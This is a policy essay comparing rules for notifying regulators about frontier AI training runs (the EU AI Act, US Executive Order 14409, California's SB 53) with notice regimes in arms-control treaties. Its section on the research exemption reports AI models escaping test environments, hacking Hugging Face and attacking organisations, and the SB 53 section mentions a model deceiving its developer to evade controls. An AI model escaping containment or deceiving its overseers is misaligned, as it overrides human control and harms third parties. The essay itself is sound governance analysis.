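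An evaluation can give the European Commission much more information than the notice. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and anything else the developer's own staff can access. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' work, so that the developer can't see what they are looking for. These powers are most useful once there is a model to examine, whereas a developer can notify the Commission before training begins.

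The Commission can act urgently if it sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary grounds to think that a developer has broken the Act. One example in the regulation is keeping a model off the market. That could protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would not stop the developer from training the model or using it internally.

A developer that fails to give a required notification may be fined, and the Commission can designate the model without one. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the developer gains no legal advantage by staying silent. If the Commission instead designates a model that did not meet the compute threshold, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, the duties begin only when the developer is told of the decision. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of a breach or, if the breach is continuing, within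 five years of its end, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Before the Commission can use these powers against a developer that has not notified it, it has to learn about the model. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, for public complaints and for companies that build on other developers' models. Most of these people are more likely to know about a model in use than one in training, though employees are the main exception. Unlike the US order, the Act also does not require reports on large computing clusters.

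Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no official list or count of notified models appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many developers have complied or whether they gave notice before training. A public list would let competitors and researchers notice if a model was missing.

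The Commission has begun asking developers for explanations. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received the requests, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. They included developers of other general-purpose models, so the figure does not show how many systemic-risk models there are.

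Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests in October as covering security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These topics mostly concern a developer's conduct, and she did not mention the purpose of training runs. In a related criticism, Martino Lena argues that developers report findings and methods to the AI Office but do not have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions that somebody made. An official may therefore receive a full account of the tests without learning why the company considered them sufficient.

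### Does the research exemption cover unreleased models?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 drew attention to a possible gap in these rules. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Advance notification of the training run would not have helped much, because a compute estimate does not show how a company will contain the model during tests.

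According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

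The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The duties fall on "providers", and a developer becomes one by placing a model on the EU market. Huxiu argues that together these definitions leave a structural gap, because a company's most dangerous model may be one it is still testing and does not intend to release. Constantin cites lawyers who also think the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

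If the exemption covered every model still in development, it would undo much of Article 52. A new model is always in development and not yet on the market while its developer pre-trains it, so hardly any developer would have to give notice before or during pre-training. The recital's point about planning would have almost no practical effect. The Commission therefore has a strong argument against the broadest reading of the exemption, but this does not establish that the Act covers a model that nobody plans to release.

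Under a narrower reading, the duty to notify depends on the developer's intentions. In its FAQ, the Commission describes the duty as applying to systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that plans to release its model in the EU would therefore have to notify the Commission before training, while one that trains a model purely for research would not. The purpose of a run would affect whether a notice is due, even though the notice does not have to state that purpose. For example, a company could train a model for research in March without notifying anyone, then decide in June to sell it. The Commission would need evidence of an earlier plan to sell the model, such as a draft launch schedule, to show that the company should have filed in March.

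The Act can apply to a model that a company uses only in-house. According to the FAQ, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that processes customers' insurance claims would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that writes an AI company's research code or helps to train its successor would qualify, because customers receive only the successor.

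The Commission can also rely on its broad view of a model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run and includes development before release. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. If the company later sells the model that escaped, or was already selling an earlier version, the Commission could treat the failed test as part of the lifecycle of a model the Act covers. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

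The inquiries may not settle the position on advance notification. They concern how OpenAI and Anthropic contained and tested their models, and the Commission could find a breach because the models belonged to a product line already on sale. That reasoning would not apply to a model that its developer never intends to release. A ruling that the definition excludes all models under test would also affect the duty to notify before training, which depends on the same definition as the duty to assess risks.

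## Is notice before release a substitute for notice before training?

Since 2025, the US has largely stopped asking companies what they plan to train. The federal government lets them train without notice but asks to see the most capable models shortly before release, and California requires them to publish a report when they release one. Notice before release can work better than notice before training for dangers that begin when outsiders get a model, because officials can test the model itself. It does much less about dangers that begin as soon as the model exists inside the company.

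### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers and to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

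The order provides for a framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer would choose these partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. Thirty days is a maximum, so a single day's access would fit the wording. An earlier draft had a window of 90 days, according to Lawfare.

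The order does not call for a compute estimate, a start date or a statement of purpose. A developer could approach the government in the middle of training, but the order does not set a time for this. Benchmarking also requires a model that is far enough along in training to test.

In section 3(c), Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models, so the order provides no basis for prior approval of training runs.

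*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, identifies several possible gaps in the order's review process. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. So far, the leading companies have not declined. Lawfare reports that OpenAI promised, within days of the order, to give the government early access, and that Anthropic welcomed the order.

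Outsiders cannot check the other two because the government has kept the framework secret. The government met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

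There are good reasons to keep some of the tests classified, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, but these reasons don't justify hiding the rule on who should come forward. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified and publishing a separate screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers can tell whether a review applies to them. A compute screen would bring back a threshold like the one in Biden's order, though companies would use it to prepare for a review before release.

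### The dispute over de facto licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was acting at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

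These events are the main evidence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that no company will treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly calls the order a de facto system of involuntary licensing and preapproval.

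The administration says participation is voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. In the order, Trump criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with industry. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without relying on an existing statute. The order names no specific statute as its authority.

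Both sides can be right about the order, because it does not compel anyone, but the government can still put pressure on developers through export controls, which do not depend on it. The events of June and July happened before the framework was ready, so they are better evidence of how the administration behaves than of how the framework operates. OpenAI waited only 12 days for its broad launch, but it could not have known the wait would be so short when it agreed.

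Some supporters of the order share part of this concern. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned that the review could still favour established companies or give future administrations too much leverage. The framework could also gain force through the courts. In *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the law firm McDermott sees a risk that the framework becomes a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company. A developer that skipped the review might then find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

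Conner's examples all concern the release of already-trained models. Even if he is right about licensing, a company can still start the largest training run in the world without telling the government.

A separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, adds some duties that could apply earlier. Six companies signed it on 29 September, and it is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The government's AI task force began work in October and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

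The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could examine a model during training if the company allowed it, but none of the dated commitments requires the company to tell the government that training has begun.

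### Who must report under California's SB 53?

California's *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later refinement. A developer that intended to pass this threshold would therefore come under the law on the first day of training.

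California's rule therefore takes effect when training starts, but it does not require developers to report that training has started. The law does not cover a developer that only plans a run, unless it has already trained or begun training another frontier model. How the law applies during training is also slightly unclear, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that duties concerning the use of its frontier models do not apply to a partly trained model still below the threshold.

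Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| What the developer must provide | Who must provide it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers | Yearly review, with major changes published within 30 days | The public |
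| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | Before deployment or at the same time | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
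| Report of an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovering the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years.

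A developer can publish the report when it deploys the model, so the state may get no warning. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a model throughout its own business without publishing a report.

The confidential summaries partly fill this gap. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal use public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the new maximum would be about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU's AI Act.

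### How SB 53 is working

Little public evidence exists yet about what developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027. The most detailed study so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

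Ziosi and coauthors treat important parts of the law as unsettled, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They think California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

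The text of SB 53 seems to provide for weaker checking than "trust but verify" suggests. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the law gives officials no power to inspect models or training records. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does give whistleblowers some legal support, by protecting employees who work on the most serious risks if they report dangers or violations.

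Another limit is that SB 53 did not cover the hacking incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

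In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). From 2027, SB 53 also requires annual advice on updating its definitions. Officials preparing that advice must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. Answering that question would make advance notification easier to add.

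### The case for waiting until release

Officials can test a finished model, but before training they can only guess what it will be able to do. A compute estimate for Mythos would have shown that a large model was coming, but not that it would be good at hacking. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a benchmark of dangerous abilities is a sturdier basis for review than the approach in Biden's order. A capability test can also catch a dangerous model that was trained with relatively little compute.

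The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not count as covered, even though Biden's order would have required a report if its training had passed the compute threshold. Agencies could add more tests, but each test detects only the danger it is designed for. A compute threshold is cruder, but it does not require officials to know in advance which danger to look for.

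Requiring notice only before release also avoids reports about plans that are never carried out. A developer may cancel a run, change the design or decide not to sell the resulting model. A cancelled run would require no paperwork, whereas under the BIS draft it could have led to seven quarters of follow-up emails.

A model's purpose is also clearer by release, because the developer has usually chosen its customers and restrictions. SB 53's requirement to publish intended uses is the closest these US rules come to requiring a statement of purpose. But the published uses describe a model that has already been trained, and they are one item in a list that also includes the developer's website.

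The effect on confidentiality is mixed. If a report filed before training leaked, a rival could learn the timing and scale of a company's next model, whereas much of an SB 53 transparency report concerns a product that customers are about to see anyway. The federal framework exposes more because it gives officials access to the model. The Congressional Research Service warns that participants could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, and that attackers could target the federal systems that hold this information.

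### What can go wrong before release?

Suppose a developer trains a model from 1 March to 1 June, and its staff then start using it. The developer releases the model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public a month later. The developer takes part in the federal framework, offers the full 30 days of access and sends its SB 53 summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Date | What happens | Federal framework | SB 53 |
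|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training starts | No set duty to report | The law covers the developer, but no report is due |
| 1 June | Training ends and staff start using the model | No set duty to report | No report is due that day |
| 30 June | The quarter ends | No set duty to report | Summary of any assessment of internal-use risk |
| 1 September | 30 days remain before partners get the model | Government access begins | No new report |
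| 1 October | Partners get the model | Period of early access ends | Transparency report due, unless partners are mainly developing or evaluating the model |
| 1 November | The public gets the model | No further step in the order | Transparency report due by now at the latest |

By the time government access begins, staff have been using the model for 92 days, and 184 days have passed since training started. The developer could have approached the government sooner. But if it postponed the release for a year, the 30-day window would start a year later, and if it never released the model, there would be no window. The EU's research exemption raises the same problem for models that nobody plans to sell.

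A thief could copy the model's weights any time after 1 June, or a partly trained version before that. A careful review in September could not undo the theft. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it treats unauthorised access or theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered the theft in July would not have to report it on that ground if nobody had been hurt.

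Employees can also give a model access to the company's code and computers long before customers can use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe how they review risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. However, developers decide what that review involves, and the summary they send to the state may arrive after the model is already in use.

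Notice before release works least well for a model that helps to build its successor. In the example, the developer can use the model to write training code and choose experiments for three months before the government sees it. If this work goes well, the model reviewed in September may no longer be the company's most capable. The company might then keep the successor for research too, and officials would again be testing an older model.

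Advance notification of the March run would not have prevented any of this on its own, but officials would have known roughly when to expect a powerful model and could have asked about security and internal use before June. Requiring notice before the first extensive internal use would address the danger more directly. But that rule would be hard to apply to companies that use partly trained versions during training, and it would give officials less time to prepare than notice before training would.

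### Disclosing how AI helps to build new models

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The framework would give the federal government a closer look at this work while its task force decides how to deal with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a duty could reveal a model's most important internal use even if the company never released the model. It would also cover what a company does with a model, which compute estimates and cyber benchmarks do not.

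One objection is that AI's contribution is hard to measure. Two companies could both report that AI wrote 90% of their code, even if it did routine programming at one and also chose the experiments that led to a better model at the other. Officials would learn more from an estimate of how much AI sped up research, but the company would have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it.

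Companies would also object to revealing their research methods, which might be more useful to competitors than the size of a run. A confidential report on who or what makes research decisions, and how much compute AI agents use, could limit what they reveal, but officials would still depend on the company's own records to check the report. If companies reported only afterward, a fast-moving project could produce the next model before the government learned how the previous model had helped build it.

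A mandatory version would also need a legal basis. Executive Order 14409 does not supply one, and the reporting scheme that Trump revoked in 2025 relied on a disputed reading of the Defense Production Act. Congress could provide a legal basis by passing a law. Otherwise, the government would have to ask companies to disclose this work voluntarily, and companies with something to hide would have little reason to agree.

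## How have arms control treaties combined advance notice with later explanation?

For decades, rival states have reported to one another, or to international inspectors, on chemicals, military exercises and nuclear plants. They report some things in advance and must give an account or answer questions later. Drafters of proposed AI agreements have borrowed from these arrangements. All three require the advance report to include a statement of purpose, which the US and EU rules on training runs do not.

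The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of the chemical industry by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), deals with armies in Europe and Central Asia. The OSCE's 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The document is not strictly a treaty, because its commitments are politically but not legally binding. Nuclear safeguards agreements allow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

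| | Chemical Weapons Convention (Schedule 2 chemicals) | Vienna Document 2011 | Nuclear safeguards (current rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in advance | Planned production, processing and consumption | Large military exercises | New nuclear facilities |
| Deadline | 60 days before the year begins; additions 5 days before they start | 42 days before the exercise | As soon as the state decides to build |
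| Statement of purpose | For each chemical | For each exercise | For each facility |
| Later account | Yearly totals, within 90 days after the year ends | Answers to questions, within 48 hours | Regular accounts of nuclear material |

### Chemicals: a plan and an account for the same plant

Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that have some commercial uses but could also serve as weapons or ingredients for them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes, but one reaction turns it into mustard gas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the treaty's detailed rules, which require a state to declare a plant site if a plant there handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical (1 tonne for thiodiglycol) in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year.

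Suppose a factory plans to make 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol between March and June 2026 and turn it into ink. Its government must declare the plan at least 60 days before the year begins, by 2 November 2025. If the factory later decides to make another 20 tonnes in September, the government must declare this at least five days before the work starts. It must also report the factory's actual total within 90 days after the year ends, by 31 March 2027. Plans for the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 1 are due earlier, 90 days before the year begins (OPCW, 2020).

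A five-day rule for additions would have closed the gap in the US draft on AI reporting. The developer that decided on 16 April to start training on 1 May would have had to report the run by 26 April instead of 15 July.

An official can compare the plan and the later account directly because both give quantities of the same chemical at the same plant. If the account shows 60 tonnes, that total consists of the original 40 and the declared addition of 20. If the government never declared the addition, it has missed a deadline, even if all of the chemical went into ink. A total of 25 tonnes would not be a breach, since plans often change, but it might be worth asking about. The comparison can miss changes in timing, because the plan must say when production will take place but the account has to give only the yearly total. A factory that planned to make its 40 tonnes in the spring but made them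 in December could therefore submit an account that matched its plan.

The government must state the purpose of the chemical in both declarations. If the factory uses the chemical on site, the government specifies the type of product. If the factory sells it domestically, the government says whether the buyer is a manufacturer, a trader or someone else, and names the final product where possible. For direct exports, it names the destination country. The declarations emphasize purpose because the Convention bans toxic chemicals as weapons but permits the same chemicals for peaceful purposes. The US and EU rules do not forbid training for any particular purpose, so officials had less reason to require a statement of purpose.

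Inspectors can test the stated purpose against the factory's records. If 40 tonnes went into ink, the records of ink production should account for roughly that amount. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy, inspectors can also examine pipes, storage areas and waste, and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. Routine inspections apply only above a higher threshold, which is 10 tonnes for thiodiglycol. The state gets at least 48 hours' notice, and no site has more than two routine inspections a year.

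Other governments receive much less information than the inspectors. On request, they can get a list of declared sites, with each plant's main activities and the names of its chemicals, but the OPCW does not have to include quantities or purposes. An AI agreement could similarly give a verifier the size and dates of each run, while telling rival states only which developers and data centres had filed a declaration.

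### What happens when a state doubts the account?

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allows any member state to ask another to clear up a doubt about compliance. The other state must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the concern and an explanation of how that information resolves it, so a general denial is not enough.

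Governments usually need information from companies to answer such questions. In the United States, BIS gives a company five working days to supply it. Allowing for a weekend, that leaves the government about three of its ten days to check the answer and send it. BIS also drafted the AI reporting rule, which would have given developers 30 days to respond.

If the reply is inadequate, the state that asked can go to the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states. The council can call for a group of experts to study the evidence. If the doubt remains 60 days after a request through the council, the state can ask for a special session of all the members. It can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection of any site in the other country, declared or not. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at its border. The council can stop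 the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

These formal powers are strong, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have worried that an inspection would fail to support their accusation, or that the accused state would respond in kind. An AI agreement could face the same reluctance if inspecting undeclared data centres required one government to accuse another.

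### Troops: 42 days' notice and its exceptions

States in the OSCE must notify each other in writing at least 42 days before a large military exercise. The notice includes the exercise's general purpose, dates, area and the forces involved. For land forces, an exercise requires notice if it reaches any one of several thresholds, and states must also invite foreign observers if it is somewhat larger.

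| Forces in the exercise | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm | 250 | 250 |

A lower threshold for notice than for observers is useful because other states learn of some military exercises they have no right to observe, and can then look for signs that these are larger than declared. The EU's AI Act uses one threshold for both notification and the heavier duties, so it has no such margin.

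The 42-day rule does not apply when a state calls an exercise without warning the troops who take part. Armies use these exercises to test whether units are ready to fight, and six weeks' public notice would spoil the test. The state has to notify others only when the activity begins, and it doesn't have to invite observers unless the activity lasts more than 72 hours. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the troops were surprised, so a state that wants to move a large force without advance notice can say that it is testing readiness. An AI rule with an exception for urgent training, such as retraining a model to fix a security flaw, would give developers a similar way to avoid advance notice.

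### Exercises just below the threshold

In September 2017, Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad ("West"). They announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that requires observers. Of these, 10,200 were to be in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia, with 250 tanks in all (NATO, 2017). Belarus gave notice of the exercise, but Russia declined to give notice of its own part.

Few outside experts believed the figure. The Helsinki Commission (2018), a US government body that monitors compliance with OSCE commitments, reports that Western officials publicly suggested it might have been manipulated to avoid full observation. *RDS Special*, by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, offers the most detailed evidence, a list of units that the institute's analysts identified from open sources and Russian statements. They counted about 48,000 troops altogether,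 including around 23,000 in the areas officially reserved for the exercise. Even the smaller number is 77% above the threshold for observers.

Estimates on the other side could also be badly wrong. Germany's defence minister had said before the exercise that Russia would send up to 100,000 troops. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* calls this "massively exaggerated", but it also calls Russia's claim to have stayed below 13,000 false. Observers could have narrowed the range, but Russia's disputed figure meant they had no right to attend.

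The threshold is easier to avoid because it counts only the troops taking part at any one time, and applies only to exercises under a single operational command. According to War on the Rocks, a US defence website, Russia typically holds simultaneous exercises near each other and says they are under separate commands. After the exercise Kavkaz 2016, the Russian news agency TASS reported that more than 120,000 people had taken part, but no more than 12,500 at once in the southern area. If both numbers were right, Russia could have run an exercise nearly ten times the threshold without having to invite anyone.

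A compute threshold that applies to each training run separately has the same weakness, but the EU's cumulative threshold avoids it. Experience with the Vienna Document also suggests that a declaration just below a threshold deserves a closer look, since anyone trying to avoid the extra duties would declare such a number.

### Russia's answers in 2021 and 2022

The Vienna Document contains a separate duty to explain. If a state is worried about another state's "unusual and unscheduled" military activity outside normal peacetime locations, it can ask for an explanation, and the other state must answer its questions within 48 hours. If the reply does not settle the matter, the state that asked can call a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all OSCE members.

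Ukraine used this procedure on 7 April 2021, as Russian forces gathered near its border. Russia replied on 9 April that it was not engaged in any significant military activity that it had to report, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*. The reply appears from the dates to have been on time, but it gave no explanation. Russia then stayed away from a meeting that 39 states attended. In *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*, the British ambassador, Neil Bush, quoted Russia as saying that it "sees no reason for the implementation of procedures" and argued that this undermined the whole purpose of the mechanism.

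Ukraine's ambassador, Tsymbaliuk (2021), said the build-up involved 110,000 troops. Russia's chief of the general staff later gave a higher figure of 300,000 for its recent military activity, although he may have been counting forces over a larger area. The US Mission to the OSCE quoted his figure and said Russia's claim to have had nothing to notify "frankly strains credibility".

Ukraine asked again on 11 February 2022. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had failed to respond, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. The Russian Foreign Ministry said it had replied that Russia was doing nothing "unusual" near the border, so there were no grounds for using the procedure. The two accounts may describe the same message, since Germany and France complained that Russia "did not reply properly" and had given no information. On 14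 February, Russia announced that it would not take part in any meetings.

The other states met without Russia on 15 and 18 February. At the second meeting, recorded in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine estimated that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near the border and in Crimea. Canada asked what Russia had to hide if its statements were true. Russia began its full-scale invasion six days later, 13 days after Ukraine's request.

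The refusal was weak evidence of what Russia would do next. Russia had given nearly the same answer in April 2021, and no full-scale invasion followed. The size and position of the forces, which other states could observe themselves, were better evidence. The procedure created a clear public record that Russia had declined to explain the forces, but it gave other states no way to force an answer.

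Belarus, by contrast, took part in the discussions that week after the Baltic states asked about its joint exercise with Russia. The EU welcomed this but said that Belarus had not been open enough about the number of troops and the scope of the activity. A state can therefore take part in the procedure without answering the main questions.

Russia argued that its activity was not "unusual" and that it therefore owed no explanation. The chemical weapons rules leave less room for this argument, because a state must reply when another state believes that something raises a doubt about compliance. A rule for AI could follow the wording of the chemical weapons rules. If developers had to explain only "significant" or "suspicious" compute use, a developer could answer every question by denying that its use was either.

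### Nuclear plants: from 180 days to the decision to build

States with comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements must give the IAEA design information about new facilities "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. Code 3.1 of the agreements' technical arrangements sets the precise timing. The original version required states to report a new facility at least 180 days before it was due to receive nuclear material. By then, a plant might be almost finished. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains that this proved too late for the agency to plan and prepare its inspections.

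In 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the provision. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises its construction. This can give inspectors several more years of warning. It also means that undeclared construction is itself a sign of a problem. Under the old rule, a satellite picture of a half-built enrichment plant would not have shown that the state had missed its deadline, which might still have been months away.

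Inspectors also use the design information years later, when they check what a plant has done. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a case at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Over almost a year, Iran estimated that it had fed 10,395 kilograms of uranium gas into the centrifuges, while the agency's checks gave 10,412. The plant recovered 9,894 kilograms as enriched product or waste, which left 518 unaccounted for, or about 5%. The agency concluded that most of it was still inside the equipment and that this was consistent with the plant's declared design. Without the design information, inspectors would have had more difficulty telling ordinary residue from diverted uranium.

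### Was the notice of Fordow early or late?

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in February 2003. In March 2007, it told the IAEA it was going back to the 180-day rule, but the agency replied that Iran could not change the arrangement on its own. On 21 September 2009, Iran disclosed in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. It said that construction had started in the second half of 2007 and that it planned to operate the plant in 2011. Whether the letter was on time depended on which rule applied. The table takes Iran's dates as given and assumes that nuclear material would arrive no earlier than 1 January 2011.

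| | Original Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of Fordow due | 5 July 2010 | Second half of 2007 |
| Iran's letter of 21 September 2009 | More than nine months early | About 21 to 27 months late |

The agency checked Iran's dates. Satellite pictures showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work had begun in 2006. If Iran had decided to build the plant in 2006, before it renounced the modified rule, its notice would have been late even by its own account of the law. The evidence did not settle when Iran decided, since a state can draw up designs before it decides to build, and Iran said that it had first prepared the site as a general emergency centre. The agency therefore asked for the original drawings and for access to the designers. It also concluded that the notice was late even if Iran decided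 in 2007.

It was less clear what kind of breach late notice was. In March 2009, before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* found Iran's late reporting of other facilities inconsistent with its obligations under the technical arrangements. But it said the delay was difficult to call a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had accepted the 180-day rule for some 22 years as meeting the wording "as early as possible". It did find Iran's refusal to let inspectors into a reactor under construction at Arak inconsistent with the agreement. After the Fordow disclosure, the New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argued that the late notice was a safeguards violation, because the modified rule was legally binding and Iran could not drop it on its own.

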